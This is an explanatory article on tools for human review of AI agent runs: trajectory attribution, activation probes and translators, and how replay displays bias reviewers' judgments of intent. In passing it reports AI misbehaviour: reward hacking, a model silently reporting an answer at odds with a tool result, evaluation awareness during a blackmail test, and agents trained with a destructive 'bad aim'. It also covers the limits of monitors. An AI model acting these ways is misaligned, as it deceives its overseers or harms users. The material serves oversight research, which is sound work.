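A reviewer of a long run needs to know which steps to read. Trajectory attribution ranks the earlier parts of a run by how much they contributed to a particular action. It is roughly the textual counterpart of a saliency map, and is meant to identify the information the agent used.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, give the example of a customer who asks about a late delivery and gets an immediate refund. Nothing in the run registers as an error. The agent had a stored memory of earlier refunds that customers had rated highly. The method finds this memory as follows:

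1. Split the run into parts, such as the customer's message, a retrieved memory or a tool result.
2. Give the agent's model only the first part and calculate the probability it assigns to the action it eventually took.
3. Add the next part and calculate the probability again.
4. Continue up to the action. Each part's score is the increase in log probability when it was added.
5. Within the highest-scoring parts, score each sentence.

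For part Cᵢ and action a, the score is

gᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the probability of a refund is 1% after the customer's question, 40% once the memory is added, and 44% after the delivery status. Using natural logarithms, the memory's score is log(0.40/0.01) ≈ 3.7 and the delivery status's score is log(0.44/0.40) ≈ 0.1.

A sentence gets a high score if removing it makes the action less likely and if it makes the action likely by itself. Qian and colleagues add these two measures, and the probability given the full text cancels out:

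score(s) = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | everything except s)

The order of the parts can distort the first stage. If two memories favor refunds, the earlier one raises the probability and the later one adds little. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which outside reviewers often can't get. The paper applies it to eight runs that the researchers constructed.

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test, with 1,351 runs, each with one part labeled as the main cause. It compares this step-by-step method with leave-one-out, which removes each part in turn and measures how much less likely the action becomes. The last column shows how often the labeled cause came immediately before the action.

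| Action to explain | Step-by-step ranks the cause first | Leave-one-out ranks the cause first | Cause came immediately before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | 62% | 37% | 29% |
| Unsafe action | 34% | 54% | 36% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 15% | 70% | 50% |
| All | 37% | 54% | 38% |

Always blaming the part just before the action would therefore have worked about as well as the step-by-step method. Leave-one-out did better overall, but its success rate on unsafe actions fell from 85% when the cause came immediately before the action to 37% when it came earlier. Reviewers most need help finding these earlier causes. Language models did much of the labeling, so some apparent misses may be due to disputable labels.

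Neither paper tests whether these rankings help people. A display that highlights a single cause could easily point the reviewer to the wrong one, so showing several candidates would be safer. The reviewer can then change a suspected input and rerun the agent.

### Rules for a trace display

Each claim in a summary should link to the input it rests on. A link from "three items added" to the cart would have exposed the missing item in the pizza order. Everyone in the third Microsoft study used the links and highlights. With that interface, people caught errors about 40 seconds sooner, and across all answers they spent an average of 12 seconds less reading, but they caught no more errors. A link therefore shouldn't come with a check mark unless something other than the agent's account confirms the claim. The researchers made these links by hand, and software that makes them automatically will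 get some wrong.

The display should also list what the agent looked for and didn't find. The best evidence for this is that half of the people concerned overlooked the estimated aquarium price. In the second study, one participant ranked the Specification first because it showed what the agent couldn't find. The list could also include assumptions and rejected options, which might counteract the narrow attention that Tang and colleagues saw. No experiment has tested such a list separately. Participants took about 135 seconds longer per answer with the Specification than with the other two summaries, but that includes time they spent thinking aloud and checking the full trace.

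Finally, reviewers should be able to get from any summary to the raw input in a step or two. Mohammadi's identical replies are the strongest argument for this, because no amount of care with the summary can reveal a skipped check. In the second Microsoft study, the eight people who ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put the full trace first on average, though it came last in overall preference. AgentGUI's layout saved 55 seconds per lookup. But even with the links, people in the third study took nearly four minutes to judge one answer, and several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday use. Full review therefore makes most sense for runs that could do serious harm. In those runs, the reviewer should also open some inputs that the summary doesn't link to, since links based on the agent's account lead only to evidence in that account.

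## Reading out what the agent took its input to mean

Even a reviewer who opens every raw input can misjudge a run, because the input doesn't show what the agent took it to mean. Suppose a delivery robot stops at an unlocked office door, turns around and leaves the parcel in the lobby. The replay shows that the robot received a sharp picture of the door and of a card reader with a green light. The heat map is bright on the card reader, and changing the light changes what the robot does. Both displays are accurate, but neither shows whether the robot took the green light to mean "locked" or knew the door was unlocked and preferred the shorter trip. In the table of verdicts, the first would be a misread input and the second might be a bad aim.

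A readout is a picture or text decoded from the agent's internal activity, which in a neural network consists of long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is used to answer one question chosen in advance, while a translator turns the activity into sentences that describe it.

### A probe for "door is locked"

Building a probe takes five steps:

1. Let the robot approach many doors, and save the activations of one layer as it faces each door.
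2. Try every handle, and label the saved activations "locked" or "unlocked".
3. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations alone.
4. Test it on new doors, including some that look locked but aren't.
5. Run it on the moment under review.

The simplest classifier multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds everything up and converts the sum into a probability:

p(locked) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

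Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A real layer has thousands of activations, but in an example with only three, where h = (0.8, −0.2, 1.5), w = (1.0, 2.0, 1.2) and b = −1.0, the sum is 0.8 − 0.4 + 1.8 − 1.0 = 1.2, and the probability is about 77%.

Suppose the test covers 1,000 new doors, of which 100 are locked. The probe flags 90 of the locked doors and 45 of the 900 unlocked ones. It makes 55 errors, an error rate of 5.5%, but answering "unlocked" every time would give only 10%. Of the 135 positive readings, 90 are right, so a positive reading means a 67% chance that the door was locked. In a building where half the doors are locked, 95% of the same probe's positive readings would be right (450 out of 475).

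But the reviewer wants to know whether the robot took the door to be locked. The door in the parcel case was unlocked, so a positive reading there belongs with the 45 "errors". Some of these may be faults of the probe, while others may be correct readings of a robot that had mistaken an unlocked door for a locked one. If 27 of the 45 were the robot's mistakes, the reading would mean a 60% chance that the robot had made one here. If none were, the reading would be no evidence of a mistake by the robot. The test can't show how many were, because its labels describe the doors and not what the robot took them to be.

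A single positive reading shows only that the robot's activity resembled its activity at locked doors. That is a reason to check further, for example whether the robot went to ask for a key. Ten positive readings within one second add little evidence, because the frames are nearly identical and the probe will tend to make the same error on all of them.

A probe also needs a consistent internal pattern to detect. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program may have no internal representation of a "discovered attack" because it finds each one through a new search of possible moves. The paper says language models probably don't work quite like this, but a habit that is obvious from behavior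 need not have a matching internal signal.

Probes are already in use on software agents. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating. The probes rely on an internal signal that accompanies the cheating. This signal is useful for deciding which runs to review, but a probe alone can't establish the title's claim that models know they are cheating, since the signal might reflect something about tasks that invite cheating.

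### Turning activity into sentences

A probe can't find what nobody thought to ask about. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a translator for Anthropic's Claude models that doesn't need a question. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on some text and save its activations at one layer, at one token (a word or piece of a word).
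2. Feed these activations to a copy of the model, which writes a short description.
3. Give only the description to a second copy, which tries to recreate the activations.
4. Measure how far the recreated numbers are from the originals. Train the first copy to write descriptions that make this distance smaller, and the second to recreate the activations more accurately.
5. After many rounds, use the first copy to describe the activations of the run under review.

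The round trip is necessary because, as Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, an introduction for general readers, explains, nobody knows what the activations encode, so nobody can grade a description directly. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared distance after the round trip) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

An FVE of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means one no better than always guessing the mean. The translators reached 0.6 to 0.8.

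This objective doesn't require readable English, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the team first trained them on ordinary summaries of the preceding text, then penalized the first copy for drifting from that style. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the English seems to carry most of the information.

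Another kind of translator takes a question along with the activations, so a reviewer could ask, "Does the robot consider the door locked?" *Activation Oracles* introduced a general version, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that after further training, such a translator can fail to report a concept that is present in the activations. The translator's failure to mention something is therefore not proof that the agent never registered it.

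A third tool, the J-lens, lists concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that also filters out spurious words. This makes the list easier to read, but a review display should keep the unfiltered list available.

### A wrong tool and a right answer

A case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows what a translation can add to a trace. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report results accurately. From the trace, which contains everything the model received, it looks as though the model lied about the tool's output.

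The translations suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later returned to that number. They mentioned deception only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The team took this to mean that Claude had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how internal features affect each other, confirmed that both numbers influenced the answer, the earlier one more strongly.

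The finding about the earlier answer is solid because two methods agree on it. It is less certain that there was no plan to deceive, since the translator reads only one layer and may have missed such a plan.

### Where translation stands

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is prioritizing such tools. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team long aimed for a complete account of how neural networks work, but now favors research that can help with safety within 18 months. Translating a model's internal states into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic runs monitors based on this method in production. But the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

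The need for these readouts is growing because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The main weakness of these translations is that they often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. For example, given a passage on Korean historical records, the translator named a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements were more often true when they described the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at neighboring tokens rather than appearing once. A display could use both findings by putting recurring themes first, and it could check every statement about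 the input against the log.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reduced the false statements in experiments with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It added a short final phase of training in which a language model rewarded true statements and penalized false ones. Using these rewards and penalties throughout training instead made the translations vague, and vague text is hard to prove wrong. The grader also ignored any statement it couldn't check, including those about the model's inner state, which are the ones a reviewer needs a translator for. If a translator gets the checkable details right, reviewers may trust its other statements more than they should.

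More training isn't always better either. Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved during the first 100 rounds, but some later fell even as the reconstructions kept improving. The choice of passage to read from also matters. Averaging the activations over a longer passage made it harder to recover a secret word that a model was hiding, because the word showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply. But averaging made it easier to notice that a model had invented a fact, as long as it didn't extend beyond the invented passage.

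Their hint test comes closest to what a reviewer would ask, which is whether something in the input caused the model's choice. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. If it chose the wrong answer, the researchers removed the mark and asked again to see whether the mark had caused the choice. A language model then tried to work this out from the translation alone. After the first 100 rounds, neither further training nor any of the improvements raised its score. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little about what the model would otherwise have done. They cite an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues in which several such tools, including translators, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behavior. A counterfactual test, such as removing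 the mark and asking again, is still a better way to find out.

### Changing the activity to test a readout

The color errors in Veikherman and colleagues' study showed that a probe can detect information the agent never used. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a related objection to translators. A good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activations, as a shelf number identifies a book, but not that the description is accurate about what the activations do.

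The standard reply is to change the model's internal activity and see whether its behavior changes too. Šekrst and Geld use as their benchmark an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5, which was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers found an internal feature for Texas and replaced it with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran similar tests on their translator. While Claude was writing a couplet, the translation of its activations indicated that it planned to end on "rabbit". The team changed the rabbit words in the translation to mouse words, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations. When they added it strongly enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and it might simply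 have made the word "mouse" more likely.

A second test avoids that problem. Claude's instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translation and applied the difference in the same way. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change to its activity had less effect.

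The team regards this as evidence that the translation captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influenced the choice, but point out that it could also be a representation of the instructions or a leaning toward certain outputs. They are right that a single behavior can't settle which of these it is.

Several behaviors might. In the parcel case, one could subtract the probe's weights from the robot's activations while the camera image stays the same:

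h′ = h − αw

The constant α sets the size of the change. If the robot now opens the door, and a random change of the same size doesn't have this effect, the reading probably tracked something the robot used. If the robot also stops looking for a key and no longer reports the door as locked, "took the door to be locked" is a better explanation than "was inclined to turn around". A large α can produce activity that would never occur naturally, so the smallest change that works is the most informative.

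### Scoring a readout without knowing the belief

We can only measure how often a readout is right about an agent's beliefs in cases where we know what those beliefs are. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that such cases are hard to find. It treats a belief as something we attribute to a system because that lets us predict what the system will do, and a model's apparent beliefs can change with the prompt.

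In the paper, researchers told Gemini, a Google model, that it was Qwen. Gemini was then very hard to talk out of this, and telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, so the researchers think the prompt had changed what it believed. By contrast, when a prompt cast Gemini as a secret agent hiding a security breach from the President, telling it to stop roleplaying almost always worked. A test of lie detectors might label "I am Qwen" as a lie and mark a detector wrong for not flagging it, even though the detector might be right.

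Training a belief into the model doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to check that the training worked. The paper describes beliefs that affect actions as well as words as more promising. Agents suit this approach better than chatbots do, because reviewers can compare what an agent says with what it does. For example, a robot might report that a door is open and then go to fetch the key.

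Tests for evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, have the same difficulty. In one safety test, Claude had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, but declined. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the translation included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". This matters for judging intent, since a model may behave well only because it suspects a test.

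Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't observe whether Claude believed it was being tested, so they changed things that should affect that belief. The translations mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often after the team made the scenarios more realistic. Steering the model's activity toward or away from suspecting a test also had the expected effect. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that tracks how artificial a prompt looks would respond in the same way. The translations are therefore good evidence that Claude distinguished tests from real use, but weaker evidence that it believed it was being tested.

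### When the reviewer cannot check the answer

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of extracting information a model holds when the reviewer can't check the answer. Suppose nobody tries the handles, and the labels for the door probe come from people watching the video. On most doors, a probe that reads out what the robot registered about the lock would do as well as one that predicts what a person would conclude from the video.

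The two probes give different answers when the video is misleading. Suppose a card reader shows red, but the door's bolt is broken and the robot has felt the door give. The first probe outputs "unlocked" and the second outputs "locked". Anyone who scores them against the video will prefer the second. Adding more labels based on video won't help, because they will all contain the same error.

Trying the handles solves the problem for doors, and including deliberately misleading ones makes it harder for the second probe to pass. But sometimes nobody can find out the truth, even afterwards, for instance when an agent proposes a plan whose consequences no person can work out. Training on cases that people can check then helps only if the readout also works on cases they can't check, and they have no way to verify that it does.

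Bazzani and Mossing test an easier version. They chose three facts that Qwen might pick up from a text but report poorly when asked: a blogger's age, the period of a book, and the native language of someone writing in English. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from translations of its own activations than from the text itself, so the translations evidently revealed knowledge that questioning Qwen about the text didn't. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone. A reviewer who had such a model wouldn't have needed the translator, though in the hard cases no stronger reader is available.

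### Do readouts help reviewers?

Most of the readers in these experiments were AI systems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the translator to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and they found the root cause more often than agents without it. Two of the researchers also graded 186 translations by hand, but only to check an automatic grader, which agreed with them 97% of the time. Bazzani and Mossing used language models as judges throughout.

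Neither paper compares people's judgments with and without a readout, and a study that does is hard to find. The results with AI agents may not apply to people, because an agent can read hundreds of translations and discount the odd ones, while a person may read three and remember the most alarming.

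## How a display biases reviewers, and how to test for it

Even an accurate display can push reviewers toward a verdict through its camera angle, its playback speed or the details it highlights. Most of the evidence concerns people judging videos of police officers, athletes and criminals. It suggests biases worth testing for, but it can't show how reviewers would judge an AI agent.

### Seeing an event from the actor's position

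Many US police officers wear a camera on the chest, and many patrol cars have one on the dashboard. A body camera shows roughly what the officer faced but little of the officer. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) reports eight experiments with 2,119 people that tested whether this difference in view affects judgments of intent. Viewers watched silent clips and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the person had acted intentionally.

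| Experiment | People | Scene | Body camera | Dashboard camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | Two police shootings and an officer breaking a car window | 5.10 | 5.61 |
| 2 | 105 | One man bumps into another | 2.66 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 220 | One woman bumps into another | 2.79 | 3.58 |
| 4 | 348 | A shooting and the car window | 5.26 | 5.82 |
| 4, told to imagine the officer's thoughts | | The same | 5.12 | 5.94 |
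| 5, neutral outcome | 260 | The same | 5.50 | 5.73 |
| 5, innocent person hurt | | The same | 5.39 | 5.86 |
| 6 | 308 | Someone tips over a cup, kicks a trash can and so on | 4.97 | 6.40 |
| 7 | 425 | The same | 5.42 | 6.61 |
| 8 | 203 | An officer's knock startles a driver, who crashes | 3.09 | 3.63 |

The body camera produced lower ratings in every row, by about 0.2 to 1.4 points. In the first experiment, it also lowered viewers' ratings of blame and of how much punishment the officer deserved.

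One possible cause is sympathy. People who see an event through an officer's camera may take the officer's side and want to avoid blame. If so, asking everyone to imagine the officer's thoughts should have narrowed the gap in experiment 4, because the dashboard group would have sympathized with the officer too. The gap was 0.82 with this instruction and 0.56 without it, but the difference was not significant. In experiment 5, some viewers learned that the broken glass had injured a baby, or that the man who was shot was an innocent father of two. The desire to avoid blame should be stronger in such cases. The gap was larger (0.47 compared with 0.23), but not significantly. The experiments therefore neither support sympathy as the cause nor rule it out.

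Experiment 6 tested a simpler explanation, that people attribute less intent to someone they can hardly see. When the wearer's arms or feet were visible in the body-camera clips, the average rating rose from 4.97 to 6.46, about the same as the 6.40 for the dashboard camera. Experiment 7 found the same pattern, and adding the wearer's name and photo to clips without visible limbs hardly changed the rating (5.48, compared with 5.42 without the photo). Across all 26 videos in the eight experiments, the share of time the actor was on screen predicted the ratings, and the type of camera made no significant difference once the analysis controlled for this.

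Turner and colleagues conclude that visible limbs draw attention to the actor, but an arm also shows how the cup fell over. Someone who sees a cup tip with no hand near it has less evidence that anybody pushed it, so a lower rating is reasonable. The photo's failure fits this explanation well, since a face draws attention to the wearer but adds no information about the act.

The acts in experiments 6 and 7 were all deliberate, so the clips without limbs made people less accurate. But neither experiment included accidental versions for comparison, so the results don't show whether visible arms helped people tell deliberate acts from accidents or just led them to rate anything on screen as more deliberate.

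#### People who read only the police report

In experiment 8, everyone read a police report about the crash, and two of the three groups also watched a video of it. All participants then rated the officer's intent and decided whether to indict on each of four charges.

| | Report only | Report and body camera | Report and dashboard camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent (1–7) | 2.10 | 3.09 | 3.63 |
| Would indict for assault | 73% | 49% | 71% |
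| Battery | 76% | 53% | 69% |
| Aggravated battery | 76% | 49% | 60% |
| Official misconduct | 79% | 65% | 79% |

People who read only the report gave the lowest ratings of intent but were the most willing to indict on the first three charges. The differences for official misconduct were not significant. Turner and colleagues had expected this group to rate intent higher than the body-camera group did. They suggest that readers may have imagined something different from what the video showed.

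This is a reason not to treat a written summary as a neutral baseline when testing a review display. Ratings of intent also only weakly predicted people's decisions to indict, so asking reviewers about intent can't replace asking them what should happen next.

#### Later studies

Other researchers have found the effect less reliably. In *Look there!*, Jones, Crozier and Strange (2019) first found that people who watched body-camera footage considered the officer's behavior more justified than people who watched surveillance footage of the same encounter did. In their second study, which compared body-camera footage with bystanders' videos, they found such a difference for only one of four encounters. They think the bias arises mainly when officers use their bodies to restrain someone, because a camera worn on the uniform can't capture those movements well.

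*What do you see?* (Korva, Bennell and colleagues, 2022) showed 330 students a staged arrest in which a man pulls away, falls and has a seizure. The students saw it from a body camera, a bystander's camera, a security camera or all three, and the angle had no direct effect on their judgments. The paper also reviews a study by Boivin and colleagues, in which police recruits who saw a staged shooting from the body camera were more likely to say that the officer had fired too early, while students showed no difference.

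These results suggest that the viewpoint can matter a good deal when it hides part of the act, and may not matter otherwise. Warning people about the bias doesn't seem to help. Korva and colleagues report that a warning failed in the study by Jones and colleagues, and Lassiter, Geers and colleagues found that the camera angle in videotaped confessions influenced mock jurors' verdicts even after an instruction from the judge. Showing both views looks more promising. Korva and colleagues also report that people in the Jones study who saw both the body-camera and the surveillance footage judged the officer much like people who saw only the surveillance footage.

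### Slow motion

Reviewers often slow a replay down to see exactly what happened. In Caruso, Burns and Converse's *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent* (2016), people watched surveillance footage of a murder or video of violent contact in professional football, at normal speed or in slow motion. Those who saw slow motion judged the act more intentional, partly because they felt the actor had more time to decide. Seeing both speeds reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

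Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016) reports a simulation of 1,000 juries, based on people's individual answers about a robbery that ended in a shooting. With normal-speed video, 39 juries were unanimously ready to convict before deliberating, compared with 150 with slow motion. Telling viewers how much time had really passed weakened the effect but again didn't eliminate it.

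Experts may be less susceptible to bias from slow motion. Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video*, showed 80 elite English soccer officials 60 fouls from foreign leagues. The officials judged the contact deliberate 53.8% of the time after seeing it twice in slow motion and 56.3% after seeing it twice at normal speed, a difference that was not significant. Slow motion made yellow-card incidents seem less severe and red-card incidents more severe, so it may have helped the officials tell them apart. But every clip lasted six seconds, so the normal-speed clips also showed more of the build-up, which may have contributed to the difference.

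An earlier study of referees, *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, found that slow motion raised the odds of a harsher penalty, so officials may not be immune to its effect.

*The impact of video speed on intention attribution* (Schütz, Betsch and Plessner, 2026) reports the most relevant result for AI agents. In three of its four experiments, the actors were animated stick figures, and people still attributed more intent to them when the video was slower.

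### What this suggests for replays of agents

A replay of a robot's camera images is much like body-camera footage. If the robot's arm is out of view, reviewers may attribute too little intent to the robot. The full-scene view beside the agent's input should help with this too. A label such as "Robot 3" in the corner probably won't help, judging by the failed photo. For a computer-use agent, the moving cursor may have the same effect as the arm, though nobody seems to have tested this.

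Stepping through a log can resemble watching extreme slow motion. A reviewer may spend ten minutes on an action that the agent chose in half a second, and then feel that the agent had plenty of time to reconsider. Reviewers who judge by elapsed time can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate how much an agent deliberated, because a language model may write pages of reasoning in a few seconds. It would be sensible to let reviewers watch a robot's run at normal speed and record a first verdict before they slow it down.

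In *Shaping Perceptions of Robots With Video Vantages*, Chan, Hauser and Modak (2025) found that how socially intelligent people thought a robot was depended on whether videos of it moving through hallways were filmed from the position of someone who meets the robot or someone watching from outside. *Point of View* (2026) compares a top-down view of a robot's route with the views of the nearest and the farthest pedestrian, because designers usually judge such routes from above. Neither study shows the robot's own camera images or measures judgments of intent, and no experiment has yet done both.

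Lower ratings of intent in this test won't necessarily indicate bias. In the deletion example, a reviewer who learns that the agent's input contained the word "duplicates" should become less suspicious. The display would be biasing reviewers if their suspicion dropped even when the input contained nothing that excused the agent.

### Upholding false alerts

A highlight can also bias reviewers by suggesting that a person or system has already found the problem. For example, the Duolingo English Test, an online exam that many universities accept, uses software that raises an alert when a test taker's typing pattern suggests they are copying a text instead of composing one. Human proctors then review the recording and decide whether to uphold the alert.

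*Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Lee, 2026), a talk by a Duolingo engineer, describes a test of the company's proctors. Researchers took old sessions with no cheating, attached fabricated alerts that pointed to specific moments, and mixed the sessions into the proctors' ordinary work. The proctors upheld half of these alerts. They had consistently scored above 90% on routine accuracy checks, so those checks evidently didn't measure whether they could reject a false alert.

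The company then changed the instructions to describe alerts as preliminary and to require proctors to find independent evidence in the video before upholding one. The proctors' rejection rate rose from 50% to 71% for fabricated alerts and from 9% to 13% for genuine ones. Suppose 100 alerts include 80 genuine and 20 false ones. Proctors would uphold about 73 genuine alerts and 10 false ones under the old instructions, and about 70 and 6 under the new ones. That looks like a good trade for an exam that affects visas and college admissions. However, the company ran the two studies one after the other and didn't assign proctors to the instructions at random, so something else may have changed in between.

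Deferring to an alert is rational when the video is unclear and nearly all alerts are genuine. But people can easily overestimate how often alerts are genuine. Lee gives the detector's false-positive rate as 1%, but the share of alerts that are right also depends on how common the problem is, as with the locked-door probe. If one test taker in 100 copied, about half of the alerts would be false even if the detector caught every copier.

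Lee also cites a study from the Wharton business school in which people answered reasoning questions with an AI assistant. Correct advice raised their accuracy by about 25 percentage points, and faulty advice lowered it by about 15. When people consulted the assistant and it gave a wrong answer, they accepted it about 80% of the time.

People can also trust an AI too little. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports this error. Designers therefore have to measure how much reviewers trust a highlight, rather than assume they trust it too much.

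### A trial with planted faults

The most direct test is to give reviewers runs whose correct verdict the researchers already know. The deletion example can supply runs for each of the five verdicts, plus runs with nothing wrong:

| Correct verdict | How to produce the run |
|---|---|
| Missing or false input | The folder holds the only copy, but the agent's input says "duplicates" |
| Input ignored | "Only copy" appears deep in a long listing. Keep the runs in which moving it to the top stops the deletion |
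| Input misread | The label is easy to misunderstand. Keep the runs in which a clearer wording stops the deletion |
| Poor reasoning | The input mentions that the company often makes backups. Keep the runs in which adding "there is no backup of this folder" stops the deletion |
| Bad aim | Train an agent to free up disk space at any cost. Keep the runs in which none of these changes stops the deletion |
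| No fault | The folder holds duplicates, and the input says so |

The bad aim has to come from training. If the researchers put it in the agent's instructions, reviewers whose display includes the inputs can read it. All the runs should end with the folder gone, so that the ending doesn't reveal the answer.

The trial then works like this:

1. Assign each reviewer at random to one of three displays: the agent's actions alone, the actions with the inputs it received, or the actions and inputs with an overlay.
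2. Make about one overlay in five false, by highlighting something that had no effect on the agent.
3. Show each reviewer a mix of runs in random order, without telling them how many are faulty.
4. For each run, ask whether the agent was at fault given what it received, which of the six verdicts fits best, and how confident the reviewer is.
5. Record how long each verdict takes.
6. Afterwards, tell the reviewers about the false overlays.

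Given how confidently some people misread the field-of-view panels, the researchers should first ask a few people what they think the overlay means.

A useful false overlay suggests a specific wrong verdict. If the agent overlooked the words "only copy", for example, the overlay could highlight them to suggest that the agent knew this was the only copy and didn't care. If 20% of reviewers choose "bad aim" without an overlay and 45% choose it with the false one, the false overlay has raised the rate of that wrong verdict by 25 percentage points. Each run should appear with a true overlay for some reviewers and a false one for others. Otherwise, reviewers may do worse with false overlays only because those runs are harder.

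*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used a similar design to test AI systems that review scientific papers. For each of two fields, it used 45 copies of papers with planted errors and 15 clean copies, and counted both the errors found and the false complaints about clean copies. In a trial with people, it would be better if half of the runs contained no agent fault, because an even split measures false accusations as precisely as missed faults.

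Reviewers who watch an agent live can interrupt it. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), people gave a robot spoken requests and said "stop" if they noticed it making a mistake. In half of the experiment, the robot's eyes showed mirror images of the regions it was attending to. The timing of each "stop" is a natural measure of how quickly reviewers respond to a mistake, and stopping a correct action counts as a false alarm.

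The fourth step asks two questions about the agent because a single answer can combine two judgments. Lee describes a detector that flags a hearing aid as headphones. A proctor who clicks "no" to spare the test taker also tells the software that it detected nothing, although it correctly found an object that looks like headphones. Likewise, a reviewer may reject an alert about an agent because the agent never received the warning, or because it received the warning and acted reasonably. The two answers should show which reason applies.

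Everything else about the displays should be the same. The clips need the same start, end and speed, and the captions need the same wording, because wording can also change the verdict. In *Speed and contextual information of a crime-related video bias* (2024), 300 people attributed the most criminal intent when the accompanying text used "hit", and less when it used "harm" or "kill". Reviewers also shouldn't learn what happened later, such as whether the loss of the folder ruined a project. *But did they get it “right”?* (Roche, Fenimore and Taylor, 2022) found that people judged the same police video differently depending on the outcome they had read about.

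### More faults found, or just more suspicion

Suppose reviewers who see only the inputs blame the agent in 60% of the runs where it was at fault (hits) and in 20% of the runs where it wasn't (false alarms). With the overlay, hits rise to 75% and false alarms rise to 35%. If a designer reports only the hits, the overlay will look like a large improvement, even though false alarms rose by the same 15 percentage points.

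A standard measure of discrimination, meaning how well people tell the two kinds of run apart, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means people can't tell the runs apart.

Inputs alone: z(0.60) − z(0.20) = 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.09

With overlay: z(0.75) − z(0.35) = 0.67 − (−0.39) = 1.06

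Discrimination is about the same. The overlay has only made people quicker to blame the agent, and they could have achieved that without it.

Greater suspicion may still be worthwhile if a missed fault could be catastrophic, but it adds many false accusations when faults are rare. If 100 of 1,000 runs are faulty, reviewers with the overlay catch 75 faults instead of 60. They also make 315 false accusations instead of 180, which is nine more for each extra fault caught.

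By the same measure, Duolingo's new instructions made the proctors better at telling genuine alerts from fabricated ones, as well as more cautious. Before the change, the proctors upheld 91% of genuine alerts and 50% of fabricated ones, for a d′ of 1.34. Afterwards, they upheld 87% and 29%, for a d′ of 1.68.

The calculation can also separate a first-person replay that informs reviewers from one that merely makes them lenient. The table gives invented figures for how often reviewers blame a bad aim:

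| Actual cause | Actions only | Replay that informs | Replay that makes people lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad aim | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| False input | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| d′ | 0.51 | 1.29 | 0.51 |

Both replays keep reviewers from blaming agents that received false input, but only the first still lets them identify agents with a bad aim. A trial that included only honest mistakes would make the two replays look equally good, and one that included only bad aims would wrongly suggest that the first has no effect.

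A test should also account for reviewers' confidence and the time they take. A good display should leave people less sure when they are wrong than when they are right, but Microsoft's redesigned trace erased this difference without changing accuracy. If the overlay group scores higher but also takes longer, the extra time may be the reason. Giving every group the same time limit would show whether it is.

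### How many judgments a trial needs

Suppose a display really raises the share of correct verdicts from 60% to 75%. A small trial can easily miss this by chance. The number of independent judgments needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the improvement (80% power). With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.75,

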